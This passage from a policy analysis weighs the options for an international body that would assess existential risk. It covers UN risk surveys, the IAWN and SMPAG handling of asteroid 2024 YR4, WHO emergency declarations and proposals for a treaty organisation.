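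Combining the findings of separate panels would not produce an assessment of existential risk. The panels use different definitions, and neither UN panel estimates how likely its worst case is. They also leave out dangers that fall between their mandates. Suppose that an AI system gave a false warning of a missile attack and a president believed it. The panel on AI is not allowed to study the warning system, because it is military, and the panel on nuclear war studies only what happens after the missiles land.

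## Could the United Nations Secretariat do the work?

The UN panels on AI and nuclear war needed a vote in the General Assembly. The Secretariat, the permanent staff who work under the Secretary-General, can start an assessment without one. It took a step towards this in 2025 and 2026, when it published reports covering 28 global risks together, which no specialised UN agency does. But both reports are based on a survey of opinions, which is weak evidence for judging whether humanity might die out.

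### What the Secretary-General can do alone

The UN Charter makes the Secretary-General the organisation's chief administrative officer. He reports to the General Assembly every year, may alert the Security Council to anything he thinks threatens peace, and may not take instructions from any government. In practice he can commission a study, appoint advisers or call experts together without asking permission. In 2023, for example, António Guterres set up a board of scientists to advise him on new technology.

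The Secretary-General can't create permanent posts or spend the UN's regular budget as he likes, because the General Assembly decides both. He also can't make a government answer a questionnaire or open its files. The projects he starts alone therefore tend to be small, and they last only while he supports them and someone funds them.

### What became of *Our Common Agenda*

On the UN's 75th anniversary in 2020, member states asked Guterres for recommendations on its future. He replied in September 2021 with the report *Our Common Agenda*. In their Effective Altruism Forum post *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*, finm and ab (2021) were surprised by how openly he wrote about existential risk. Toby Ord had been one of his outside advisers.

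Guterres proposed a Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report every five years, which would draw on UN bodies and outside experts and might resemble the IPCC's work in some respects. A Futures Laboratory would examine how major policies affect the future and report regularly on "megatrends and catastrophic risks". A special envoy would represent the people expected to be born over the coming century. He also wanted a declaration on future generations, an emergency platform for global crises, and a new role for the UN's Trusteeship Council, which has had no territories to supervise since Palau became independent in 1994.

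The General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future at the Summit of the Future, held in September 2024, a year later than planned. In the Pact, governments warned of "rising catastrophic and existential risks", but they did not give any UN body the job of assessing them.

Governments adopted the Declaration on Future Generations, but it is not legally binding, and its promises to use science, data and foresight are general. They will review it at a high-level meeting during the Assembly session that opens in September 2028. They noted the Secretary-General's proposal for an envoy, which in UN language means that they neither endorsed it nor offered to pay for it. Guterres does not appear to have appointed one. Governments gave the Trusteeship Council no new role. A new role would probably have required amending the Charter, and all five permanent members of the Security Council must ratify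 any amendment.

The stronger versions faced several obstacles. Some developing countries worried that concern for people not yet born would draw money and attention away from poor people today. New posts are unpopular when the UN is short of cash. Guterres also wanted a text everyone could accept, and general promises are easier to accept than new institutions. Even so, Russia tried at the last minute to add a clause against interference in countries' domestic affairs, and the Assembly had to vote not to consider it.

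The Futures Laboratory and the risk report fared better because Guterres could start both himself. A UN Futures Lab now exists and wrote the scenarios for the first risk report, but this work is much less than the regular reporting on catastrophic risks that he had described. In 2021, finm and ab warned that ambitious talk at the UN usually doesn't lead to concrete changes. They also noted that UN offices tend to last long once created, which is a good reason to want a formal mandate and not just a Secretary-General's initiative.

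### The survey of 2024

The United Nations (2024) put 2024 on the cover of its first Global Risk Report but released it on 3 July 2025, according to The Independent Panel's *UN Global Risk Report Highlights Pandemic and Biorisk Vulnerabilities* (2025). The UN had promised to release the report before the Summit of the Future.

Guterres's planning staff and their partners drew up a list of over 100 risks from more than 40 existing reports. Researchers at the University of Denver estimated how likely each risk was to occur by 2050 and what effects it might have. More than 20 specialists, most nominated by UN bodies, reviewed a shorter list. The Secretary-General's senior managers then approved a final list of 28, from debt crises to weapons of mass destruction.

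The survey received 1,786 responses between February and May 2024. The UN kept 1,111 of them, from 136 countries, and most of those it discarded were incomplete. The largest groups were risk experts and academics (436) and civil society organisations (387). Another 106 people worked in business and 86 for the UN. Only 83 answered for member states, one per state, so 110 governments are not represented. Europe and Northern America supplied 46% of all respondents, while Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, where more than a quarter of humanity lives, supplied 8%.

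Respondents rated how likely each risk was to harm a large part of humanity by 2050, and how severe the harm would be, on scales from 1 to 7. The UN combined the two ratings into a score for importance. It doesn't print the formula, but the results fit a simple product:

importance = likelihood × severity, with a maximum of 7 × 7 = 49.

For preparedness, respondents gave three ratings, again from 1 to 7, for how well international institutions could identify a risk in advance, make it less likely and limit the damage. The preparedness score is the average of the three. Each person rated five risks chosen at random, so each risk received about 200 ratings at most.

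The table shows the results for the categories closest to existential risk. "Global Vulnerabilities" is the UN's name for 11 risks that respondents considered important and thought institutions were poorly prepared for.

| Risk | Importance (rank) | Preparedness | Global Vulnerability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction on climate change | 37.2 (1st) | 4.8 | No |
| Large-scale natural hazards | 35.0 (4th) | 4.4 | Yes |
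| Large-scale war | 32.6 (10th) | 4.3 | No |
| Biorisks | 32.3 (11th) | 4.3 | Yes |
| New pandemic | 32.1 (12th) | 4.2 | Yes |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 31.1 (16th) | 4.2 | No |
| AI and frontier technologies | 31.0 (17th) | 4.1 | Yes |
| Space-based events | 23.4 (28th) | 3.6 | No |

Most of these scores are very close together, and the UN gives neither margins of error nor the cut-off for a Global Vulnerability. War scored slightly higher than biorisks on importance and, after rounding, the same on preparedness, but only biorisks made the list. There is no sign that the Secretariat left out war and weapons of mass destruction to avoid offending member states, but it should publish its rule for inclusion because some readers will suspect that it did.

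### Can a survey of perceptions serve as an assessment?

The severity scale is the most serious problem. Suppose someone gives a debt crisis 6 for likelihood and 5 for severity, and a nuclear war 2 and 7. Their importance scores are 30 and 14, so the debt crisis looks about twice as important. The war might kill billions of people, but its severity score can be only 1.4 times the debt crisis's because the scale stops at 7. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity and one that killed everybody would both receive a 7.

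The definitions make existential risks even harder to pick out. The UN counts anything with a "significant negative impact on a large portion of humanity", with no threshold for deaths. Its description of AI risk mentions inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation but not loss of human control. Weapons of mass destruction include both chemical and nuclear weapons, and natural hazards range from bad weather to volcanic eruptions. People worried about droughts and people worried about supervolcanoes would therefore both have given natural hazards a high score.

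The United Nations (2024) told survey respondents that they needed no specialised knowledge of any risk. This is reasonable for a survey of opinion, but it limits what the answers can show about preparedness. Respondents rated institutions as less able to identify space-based events in advance than any other risk. Yet asteroids have a UN committee and a warning network, and few of the other hazards have anything as good. The category also includes solar storms, which may explain some of the low score. Some respondents may also not have known that the network exists.

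Perceptions also follow the news. For the 2026 edition, released on 15 September, the UN surveyed about 1,300 people between 19 February and 24 April, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026). The UN reports that pandemics and biorisks fell more in perceived importance than any other risk, and observes that attention has shifted six years after Covid-19. Nothing suggests that the danger itself had fallen. In 2025, Helen Clark, who co-chairs the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, had used the first edition to urge leaders to act on pandemics. A government that based its spending on the rankings would have had reason to invest in pandemic preparedness in 2025 and to cut back a year later.

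Press coverage of the new edition shows how easily people can misread such rankings. allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* put war at the top of respondents' fears, although they still rated inaction on climate change the most important risk. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reported that war rose 16 places in the ranking of how soon people expected each risk. Thirty-six percent of respondents expected war to harm a large part of humanity within a year. The 2024 questionnaire offered no such option, so the change in that figure is unknown. Respondents were also anonymous in 2024, which makes it hard to tell whether people changed their minds or different people answered.

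The UN is suitably cautious about the rankings. Hürriyet Daily News quotes it as saying that they "measure perceptions of risk", and allAfrica reports its warning that environmental risks may rank lower only because they are less visible. The UN defends the method on the grounds that perceptions influence what governments fund and which policies they support. That is true, and it is a reason to find out what officials believe, but the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), the 21st edition, already draws on a similar survey of more than 1,300 experts. The UN's most useful addition is the question about international institutions, because it is in a position to improve some of them.

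A survey of perceptions could accompany an assessment of existential risk but can't serve as one, even with better questions, because most respondents have no special evidence about the extreme cases. If specialists considered engineered pandemics a growing danger while officials ranked them lower every year, the Secretariat would know where it needed to explain the evidence better. It could start by publishing the Denver researchers' estimates of likelihood, which it used to shorten the list but left out of the report. Those estimates probably have flaws, but other researchers could check them.

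### Widening the disaster office

UNDRR, the UN's disaster office in Geneva, supported work on the first risk report and has already worked on catastrophic hazards with outside researchers. Since 2001 its core mandate has been to act as the focal point for disaster reduction across the UN. It helps states carry out the Sendai Framework and reports on their progress. The framework covers rare and frequent disasters, and natural and man-made hazards, including technological and biological ones. On paper, a supervolcano, an asteroid impact or an engineered pandemic could therefore fall within UNDRR's work.

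Nuclear war fits less easily within the framework, because governments excluded armed conflict from man-made hazards when they agreed on definitions in 2017. UNDRR's hazard catalogue does list armed conflict and nuclear hazards, but it can't change what governments have asked the office to do. The framework does not exclude AI, which could count as a technological hazard, but disaster agencies have little experience with systems that people might lose control of.

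Disaster agencies' work is narrower than the framework allows. Stauffer and colleagues found that governments have built their systems for events with a known frequency and manageable severity, and that risk assessments put the most likely and frequent events first. This makes sense for an agency that has to deal with floods every spring, but it means the worst cases rarely get priority. Sundaram and Mani add that some institutions may not recognise that a danger within their remit could become catastrophic.

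To take on existential risk properly, UNDRR would first need a clear decision from governments, which could come in a General Assembly resolution or in whatever replaces the Sendai Framework when it expires in 2030. The text would have to include the consequences of war, at least for food, health and shelter, and to name disasters large enough to overwhelm every national government at once. UNDRR would then need people who understand nuclear strategy, AI, biological weapons and forecasting. It would also need agreements with the World Health Organization, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the UN's disarmament office, so that it used their knowledge instead of duplicating it.

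UNDRR could begin part of the work under its present mandate by studying a worldwide harvest failure after a huge volcanic eruption, including how long food stocks would last, which crops would survive and which countries would stop exporting. Many of the findings would also apply to a nuclear winter, so governments would learn more about surviving a nuclear war without having to accept a study of their own weapons.

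Poorer countries might still object, and they would have good reason to if UNDRR moved staff to disasters that may never happen. They depend on it for help with storms, floods and earthquakes, which kill people every year. Sundaram and Mani argue that preparing for extreme events also helps with smaller ones. This is convincing for food reserves and emergency communications, but much less so for research on losing control of AI. Any new work should therefore come with new money. UNDRR relies mostly on voluntary contributions, so donors would have a large say in whether the work happened.

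### Close to governments

The Secretariat can work quickly when nothing has to be negotiated. The 2026 report came out less than five months after the survey closed, far faster than an IPCC report. The Secretariat can also draw on knowledge from across the UN in a way few university centres could arrange. Staff working on peacekeeping, health, food aid and disarmament helped with the first edition's list of risks, as did the five regional commissions. Its access to governments is a limited advantage, since fewer than half of them contributed a usable response in 2024.

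Independence is the harder problem. The Charter protects the Secretary-General from instructions, but any permanent member of the Security Council can veto his reappointment, as the United States did to Boutros Boutros-Ghali in 1996. A Secretary-General hoping for a second term therefore has a reason not to publish a chapter on how American, Russian or Chinese nuclear doctrine could lead to disaster. The first risk report singles out no country as a source of danger. In the worst of its four scenarios, ice shelves collapse and the sea floods coastal cities. None of the four includes a nuclear war, which an assessment of existential risk would have to cover.

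The Secretariat could model a broader assessment on the UN's 1988 report on nuclear war, which a group of experts prepared at the General Assembly's request, and guarantee the experts the final say on the text. A government that disliked a finding would then have to argue with the experts, and the Secretary-General could truthfully say that he had no power to change it. He would still choose or propose the experts, so the selection process would need to be open.

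The work also depends heavily on Guterres. The first Global Risk Report cites his 2021 proposal as its basis, and he also promised a 2026 edition. His second term ends on 31 December 2026. His successor could continue, improve or drop the series without any government's consent. Two reports are also too few to have won the series many supporters who would protest if it ended.

### The UN's shortage of money

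The UN's finances make a new permanent office unlikely. For 2026, Guterres proposed a regular budget of about $3.24 billion, some 15% less than in 2025, and wanted to abolish nearly a fifth of the posts it funds. The General Assembly approved about $3.45 billion, a cut of roughly 7%. The UN may not receive all of this, because several countries pay late or not at all. Unpaid contributions reached a record of almost $1.6 billion at the end of 2025, and in January 2026 Guterres warned member states that the organisation risked financial collapse. The UN's rules also require it to credit unspent money back to its members, including money it never received.

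The cuts also affect how governments regard new reports. The Secretariat produced about 1,100 reports in 2024, and its own review found that one in five was downloaded fewer than 1,000 times. A Secretary-General who is asking for fewer reports would find it awkward to request another large one every few years, unless governments had first agreed to respond to it. In the 2026 survey, 86% of respondents thought funding for preventing and reducing risks was inadequate, but that does not mean their governments will pay for another assessment.

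Voluntary contributions are more promising. Finland, Germany, Norway, Portugal and Singapore paid towards the first risk report, and a trust fund could support a few analysts without adding to the regular budget. Donors should commit for at least five years, more of them should come from outside Europe, and no single government should pay most of the cost.

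## Should the body also issue warnings and prepare responses?

Assessments made every year or every five years are too slow for an immediate danger, which also requires a response planned in advance. States already have international arrangements to warn of asteroids and pandemics and to respond to them. Asteroids are the simpler case, and astronomers first used the asteroid warning system for a real threat in 2025.

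### Two bodies for asteroids

In February 2013 a rock about 18 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people. That month a UN working group, which had been studying the danger from such objects for years, recommended two new bodies. The General Assembly welcomed the plan in December.

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) finds asteroids, tracks them and warns of possible impacts. Its members are observatories, space institutions and individual astronomers. Membership grew from 61 in February 2025 to 81 by October. IAWN is independent of the UN, and a NASA official coordinates it. To join, an observatory normally needs a record of regular, accurate measurements and a station code from the Minor Planet Center, which collects asteroid observations from around the world.

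The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) plans missions to inspect or deflect a dangerous asteroid. Its 20 members are mainly space agencies, including those of China, Japan and Pakistan. The European Space Agency chairs it, and the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs provides the secretariat. SMPAG can only recommend a mission, so governments would have to decide whether to build and pay for one.

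The two bodies agreed in advance when each should act. The table compares the thresholds in SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018) with the figures for asteroid 2024 YR4, which caused the 2025 alert.

| Step | Chance of impact | Size | Time until impact | Did 2024 YR4 qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Over 1% | Over 10 m | No limit | Yes |
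| Planning on the ground begins | Over 10% | Over 20 m | Within 20 years | No, it peaked at 3.1% |
| SMPAG starts planning missions | Over 1% | Over 50 m | Within 50 years | Uncertain, as estimates ran from 40 to 90 m |

SMPAG describes the 1% threshold as a compromise between alarming people and warning them too late. Planning on the ground starts at 10% because by then astronomers can say much more precisely which places are at risk. Missions need an earlier start because engineers may want to send one spacecraft to study the asteroid before sending another to deflect it.

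A simple rule from decision theory helps to explain why different steps need different thresholds. If acting would prevent the whole loss, it is worth acting when

probability > cost of acting ÷ loss avoided.

Suppose an impact would cause $10 billion of damage. Spending $10 million on planning is worthwhile if the chance of impact is above 0.1%, but a $1 billion evacuation is worthwhile only if the chance is above 10%. These figures are invented, but they show why a warning system should begin with cheap steps, such as booking more telescope time, and leave expensive ones until the evidence is stronger.

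### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A survey telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. Centres at NASA and ESA and an Italian service called NEODyS calculate the risk of impact independently, and all three soon found a small chance that the asteroid would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4 during a Torino scale level 3 alert* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes how observatories sent in new measurements almost every day in January, until the chance passed 1%.

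According to SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025), IAWN's leaders waited until the three centres agreed on this before preparing a warning. They issued it on 29 January as IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), which put the chance of impact at 1.3% and listed the places where the asteroid might land, from the eastern Pacific across South America and Africa to South Asia. The blast could cause damage up to 50 km away. The UN space office passed the warning to all member states, the first time it had done so for a real asteroid.

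SMPAG met two days later and again on 5 February, when the chance had risen to 1.6%. It decided both times that it was too early to recommend a mission. One difficulty was that nobody knew whether the asteroid was larger than 50 metres.

By then the asteroid was moving away and had become so faint that only larger telescopes could detect it. Time on these telescopes is scarce, so IAWN had observers share their plans with each other. This avoided needless duplication, but Micheli and colleagues add that the observers deliberately kept some overlap so that no result depended on a single observatory. A full moon then stopped observations for about a week.

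Asteroid 2024 YR4's chance of impact peaked on 18 February at 3.1%, or 2.8% on ESA's calculation. The next day, measurements from the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved it, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025). It fell below 1% by 21 February. On 24 February, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put it at 0.004%, or one in 26,000, and ended the alert.

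A chance of about 4% remained that the asteroid would hit the Moon. Astronomers had expected to wait until 2028 to observe it again, but the James Webb Space Telescope found it in February 2026. The new measurements showed that it will miss the Moon by more than 20,000 km, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026). Webb had measured the asteroid's size in March 2025, at about 60 metres. SMPAG's condition on size had therefore very probably been met, but astronomers learned this only after the danger to Earth had passed.

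### Why the chance rose before it fell

Small errors in a measured orbit grow over the years. In early 2025 astronomers could say only that on 22 December 2032 the asteroid would be somewhere in a long, thin band of space, and the Earth happened to lie in that band. The astronomer Richard Binzel compared the band to a strand of fettuccine lying across the Earth, as Smithsonian magazine's *Chance of Asteroid Strike in 2032 Drops Sharply After Record-Setting Rise* reports. If every position in the band is equally likely, then

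chance of impact ≈ width of the Earth ÷ length of the band.

The Earth is 12,742 km wide. If the band is 1,000,000 km long, the chance is about 1.3%. Suppose that better measurements shorten the band to 400,000 km and the Earth is still inside it. The chance is now about 3.2%, although the asteroid's path has not changed. If the next measurements shorten the band again and leave the Earth outside it, the chance drops to almost zero.

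This also shows why the rise was no reason to expect an impact. When the band shrinks from 1,000,000 km to 400,000 km, there is only about a 40% chance that the Earth will still be inside it. If the Earth is outside it, the probability of impact falls to zero. The average of the two outcomes is 0.4 × 3.2%, or 1.3%, the same as before the band shrank.

The real calculation is more complicated because some positions in the band are more likely than others, and the Earth's gravity makes it a slightly larger target than its width suggests. The centres simulate many orbits that fit the measurements and work out what share of them hit the Earth.

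Someone who saw the chance go from 1.3% to 1.6% to 3.1% in three weeks could easily have expected it to keep rising. IAWN had told readers in its first warning that the chance might climb to a few tens of per cent by April but would more likely fall back below 1%. Any body that publishes changing probabilities should do the same. It should also explain that most warnings issued at 1% will turn out to be false alarms, or people may stop listening after the third or fourth.

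### The response is less ready

In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit, so deflection is possible. International planning for it is less advanced. From August 2024 to May 2025, SMPAG's members rehearsed their response to an invented asteroid, working on spacecraft, costs and communication. But SMPAG's *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) shows that its plan for a credible threat was still a draft in October 2025. A study of nuclear explosives, which might be the only option for a large asteroid or a late warning, was also unfinished. The 1963 test ban treaty forbids nuclear explosions in space, so states would also have to resolve whether they could legally use them. SMPAG has a group of lawyers for such problems, but the funding for its coordinator ran out in August 2024.

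Emergency services have had little part in the system so far. The next big exercise is due in Montreal in May 2027. IAWN's *Summary* (2026) records a suggestion to start the exercise with a chance of impact above 10%, so that emergency services have a reason to take part. The 2025 alert was also a limited test, because an asteroid 60 metres wide can destroy a city but can't threaten civilisation.

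### How the WHO declares an emergency

The International Health Regulations are legally binding on 197 parties, including nearly every country. A country that detects an unusual outbreak must assess whether its effect on health is serious, whether it is unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these four conditions are met, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours. The WHO can also follow up reports from other sources and ask the country to confirm them.

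Under Article 12 of the International Health Regulations, the WHO's Director-General decides whether an outbreak is a public health emergency of international concern. The outbreak must be an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The Director-General consults the country concerned and a committee of outside experts, and considers the scientific evidence and the risk of spread. Neither the country nor the committee can stop a declaration. In July 2022, for example, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox although nine members of the committee were against it and six were in favour.

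Tedros declared an emergency over Covid-19 on 30 January 2020, when there were fewer than 100 confirmed cases outside China. Many governments did little until 11 March, when he called it a pandemic. That word had no legal meaning in the Regulations, but it got far more attention than the formal declaration.

In 2024 WHO member states added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". According to the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024), the disease must be spreading widely in several countries, exceeding what their health systems can cope with and causing substantial social or economic disruption. A high risk of these things is enough, so the Director-General need not wait for them to happen. The disease must also require rapid international action involving the whole of government and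 society. States rejected a proposal for a lower level of alert, for outbreaks that are not yet emergencies, so the WHO still has no formal alert for the early period when action is cheapest.

The amendments took effect in September 2025, but eleven states have rejected them. Seven of the eleven say their parliaments must approve the changes first. The United States and a few others mainly object that the amendments interfere with their sovereignty. South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, calls the rejections misguided.

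A declaration obliges governments to do little. It allows the WHO to issue temporary recommendations, for example on testing travellers, but the Regulations define these as "non-binding advice". Most of the binding duties, such as reporting outbreaks and maintaining laboratories, apply whether or not there is a declaration. A country that goes further than the WHO advises and seriously disrupts travel must explain its reasons, but faces no penalty if it doesn't. A declaration works mainly by drawing attention and money to an outbreak.

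Unlike asteroid sightings, disease outbreaks also give countries a reason to report late, because a report can lead to travel bans and lost tourism. When South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, dozens of governments banned flights from southern Africa.

### Checking whether anyone is ready

The WHO and the World Bank set up the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board in 2018, after a large Ebola epidemic in West Africa. This independent group of political leaders and health experts was meant to judge whether governments and international organisations were ready for a health emergency, not to track outbreaks or declare emergencies. The board's remit included assessing the WHO, even though the WHO housed its secretariat.

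In its first report, in September 2019, the board warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world's economy. Covid-19 appeared about three months later. The board had identified the right kind of danger, but three months was too short to fix the weaknesses it described, and the board had no power to make anyone fix them. Its experience is still useful for a body that assesses existential risk, because reporting on preparedness doesn't require predicting when a disaster will happen. Anyone can check whether a country has a stock of masks or a plan to distribute food.

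### The Emergency Platform

No comparable system exists for a crisis that affects many fields at once. António Guterres proposed an Emergency Platform for such crises in *Our Common Agenda* in 2021 and published a detailed plan in March 2023. The platform would be a set of agreed procedures rather than a permanent organisation. It would bring together governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and others when a shock hit several regions and sectors. Guterres's examples included a pandemic, a large environmental disaster, a breakdown of the internet and an event in outer space.

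Under the plan, the General Assembly would give the Secretary-General standing authority to start the platform. He would consult the presidents of the Assembly and the Security Council and the countries concerned, but would not need a vote. The platform would run for a limited time. Supporters had Covid-19 in mind, when health ministries, finance ministries and shipping companies each dealt with part of the same crisis and nobody was responsible for coordinating them.

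Some governments disliked giving the Secretary-General so much discretion. They worried that he might declare a global shock to interfere in a country's affairs or bypass the Security Council. This worry had some basis, because the plan set no numerical threshold for a shock. But Guterres could only have convened people, not ordered governments to act. Other governments asked what the platform would add to the UN's existing humanitarian coordination.

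Governments did not approve the platform in the Pact for the Future of September 2024. They instead asked the Secretary-General to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response to complex global shocks, within his existing authority and in consultation with member states. They also specified that armed conflict is not in itself such a shock. The Secretary-General can still call a meeting, but the response to the next crisis will probably begin with a discussion of who should be invited.

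### Which dangers suit a public alarm?

Asteroid warnings work partly because astronomers can measure the danger. Observatories in many countries can check an asteroid's position, and the three centres can each repeat the calculation. Governments and astronomers had also agreed on the thresholds years before 2024 YR4 was discovered, so nobody could accuse them of choosing 1% to suit the case. No government was responsible for the asteroid, so none had a reason to deny that it was coming.

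Even an attempt to deflect an asteroid could cause a dispute between countries. A push that was too weak might move the point of impact from one country to another, and the second country would have reason to blame whoever made the attempt. SMPAG has not finished its work on the consequences of a failed mission or the criteria for choosing where to steer an asteroid.

Supervolcanoes come closest to asteroids in these respects. Instruments can detect earthquakes, rising ground and gas before an eruption, and no government is to blame for a volcano. But the signs are ambiguous. The ground around Campi Flegrei, near Naples, has risen and fallen for decades without a large eruption. There is also no international threshold for a warning, and no organisation has the authority to issue one. Agreeing on a threshold and on who should issue warnings would be cheap and fairly uncontroversial.

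The signs of an approaching nuclear war, such as missile movements and changes in alert levels, are mostly secret. A public warning would also have to name the countries involved, and if an international body announced that one nuclear power was about to attack another, the second might strike first. A yearly symbol such as the Doomsday Clock avoids this problem but can't warn of an imminent attack. Private contacts between the governments concerned are much safer in a crisis.

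With AI, companies hold most of the evidence, in test results and incident records. They have commercial reasons to play it down, and governments have not agreed on a threshold for an international alert. Even the UN panel's quick brief on the OpenAI agents would have come far too late if a system had been spreading at the time. In an engineered pandemic, the WHO could detect the first patients, but it has no means of watching the people who might be designing the pathogen.

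The dangers that are easiest to warn of worry specialists less than some others do. Sundaram and Mani describe a 2025 study in which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh considers asteroids, volcanoes and space weather unlikely to end humanity. He is much less certain about nuclear war, biological agents, climate change and AI, all of which involve human decisions. A new body that copied the asteroid system for every hazard would therefore work best for natural hazards, where it is least needed.

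### Together or apart?

There is a good case for putting assessment, warning and response in one organisation. The people who plan a response know which facts they need, and assessors can pass on new findings without waiting for another body to meet. At the WHO, for example, staff track an outbreak, the Director-General declares an emergency, and teams then help the countries affected. During an epidemic that doubles every few days, a week spent passing information between organisations would lead to many more deaths.

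An organisation that depends on a government's cooperation will hesitate to criticise it. In January 2020, WHO leaders publicly praised China for its openness, but recordings of internal meetings later showed officials complaining that China was holding back data. The leaders may have been right to stay polite, since WHO needed access to the country. But an assessor has to be able to report that a government is hiding something. If the assessor also ran the response, it would be judging its own preparations, and it might exaggerate a danger to get money or play one down to hide a mistake.

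Assessments also take longer to prepare than warnings, so a committee that had to do both would either rush its reports or delay its warnings.

In the asteroid system, IAWN decides whether to issue a warning, SMPAG recommends a response, and governments decide whether to launch anything. The people involved overlap somewhat, because NASA provides IAWN's coordinator and one of the three centres that calculate the risk, and also takes part in SMPAG. The shared thresholds connect these decisions, so IAWN doesn't have to persuade SMPAG to meet.

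A body that assessed existential risks could fit into an arrangement like this without sounding alarms or running relief operations itself. It could help set thresholds and check whether anyone was responsible for acting on them. It could also send a short notice to a named recipient if the evidence changed a great deal between reports. It should leave asteroids to IAWN and outbreaks to the WHO, and concentrate on hazards that have no such system.

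A very large volcanic eruption shows how the work could be divided. When Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, satellites soon measured roughly 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide in the atmosphere, and the Earth later cooled by about half a degree. The assessors could work out in advance how much sulphur would endanger the world's harvests. Space agencies would measure the sulphur within days of an eruption, and if the amount passed the agreed level, the UN's food agencies and the main grain exporters would start carrying out plans they had rehearsed. They would have some months to act before the first harvest failed.

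## Which form suits which task, and would states support it?

An assessor that leaves warnings and relief work to others could still take several forms. Intergovernmental panels, independent UN panels and Secretariat offices already exist for narrower subjects and have track records. The others are a treaty organisation with its own powers, a group of institutions outside government, and a network of national risk offices. Rhodes and Kemp know of only a handful of studies on whether international law or the UN is fit to deal with dangers of this size, so any comparison of the six forms relies partly on analogy.

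### Seven features, written for New Zealand

Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, argue that a body governing extreme risks should have seven features. They derived each feature from a way governments fail, often using New Zealand as the example. The last column of the table applies the features to an international assessor.

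| Feature | Failure it should prevent | What it would mean internationally |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory | Pandemic plans covered influenza but not coronaviruses | Look for dangers without precedent |
| Central | Every department thinks its own risks are important, and methods differ | Use the same questions and definitions for all hazards |
| Coordinating | Dangers that cross departments belong to nobody | Agree with the WHO and other agencies on who studies what |
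| Apolitical | Short election cycles interrupt long projects | Take no instructions from governments |
| Transparent | The national risk register is secret | Publish sources, estimates and dissents |
| Adaptive | Institutions defend their procedures instead of examining them | Update reports when the evidence changes |
| Accountable | Nobody has to answer for overlooking a danger | Have a named head and regular outside reviews |

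Boyd and Wilson compared eight structures for New Zealand. The most senior decision-makers already listened to a risk team in the prime minister's department, but the team kept its register, which reportedly covers 42 risks, from the public. The chief science adviser's office had started a series of reports on risk, which stopped when the adviser, Peter Gluckman, left and the government changed. Gluckman wanted the Auditor-General to oversee risk assessment. Boyd and Wilson thought the task might get too little attention there, as one duty among many.

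They chose a new parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks, who would work with a committee of MPs. New Zealand already has such a commissioner for the environment, who reports to Parliament rather than ministers. A law would guarantee the new office's funding and fix the dates of its reports. The commissioner could also help government departments with the briefings on long-term risks that they have had to publish every three years since 2022.

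The comparison is a little unfair to the existing offices. Boyd and Wilson mark them down for known faults, but credit the commissioner with all seven features because Parliament could design the office that way. Proposals for new international bodies have the same advantage over the bodies they would replace. Boyd and Wilson do admit one weakness in that a government could ignore the commissioner, as governments sometimes seem to have ignored the environment commissioner.

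Most of the seven features carry over to the international level, but the commissioner doesn't, because there is no world parliament. In New Zealand, Parliament makes the commissioner independent and accountable. It protects the office from ministers and can question ministers who disregard the commissioner's advice. The UN General Assembly can request a report, but it can't remove a government that ignores the report.

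It is therefore harder for an international body to be both apolitical and accountable. If states hold it to account by controlling its text and yearly budget, it isn't apolitical, but governments have less reason to listen to a body that answers to nobody. A reasonable compromise is for states to approve the experts, the questions and a budget covering several years, while the experts control what the report says. The UN panel on AI already works roughly like this, except for the budget.

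### A treaty organisation with powers of its own

Some proposals go well beyond assessment. In *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (2013), Grant Wilson, a lawyer at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, outlined a single treaty on bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. (He is not the Nick Wilson of the New Zealand article.) He argued that the rules have to apply everywhere because dangerous work can move to wherever they are weakest. His example was Richard Seed, an American physicist who wanted to clone a human being and threatened to do it in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned cloning.

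Under the treaty, a body of scientists, lawyers, officials and civil society representatives would decide whether there were "reasonable grounds for concern" about a technology. If so, every member state would have to apply the restrictions the body chose, from safety rules to a total ban, and the developers would have to rebut the concern before they could continue. Where nobody could estimate the probability of a disaster, the body could still require cheap precautions against the worst case, such as a failsafe in any superintelligent AI system that controls weapons.

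The same organisation would register and inspect dangerous laboratories, and could make scientists leave sensitive details out of their publications. Either an international court or special national courts would hear disputes.

States could overrule the experts, but Wilson suggests requiring a majority or two-thirds of the parties to do so. If all 193 UN members joined, that would be 97 or 129 votes. A restriction on AI could therefore stand even if the United States, China and every other country with a large AI industry opposed it. This would give those countries a strong reason not to join, and a treaty without them would regulate very little AI.

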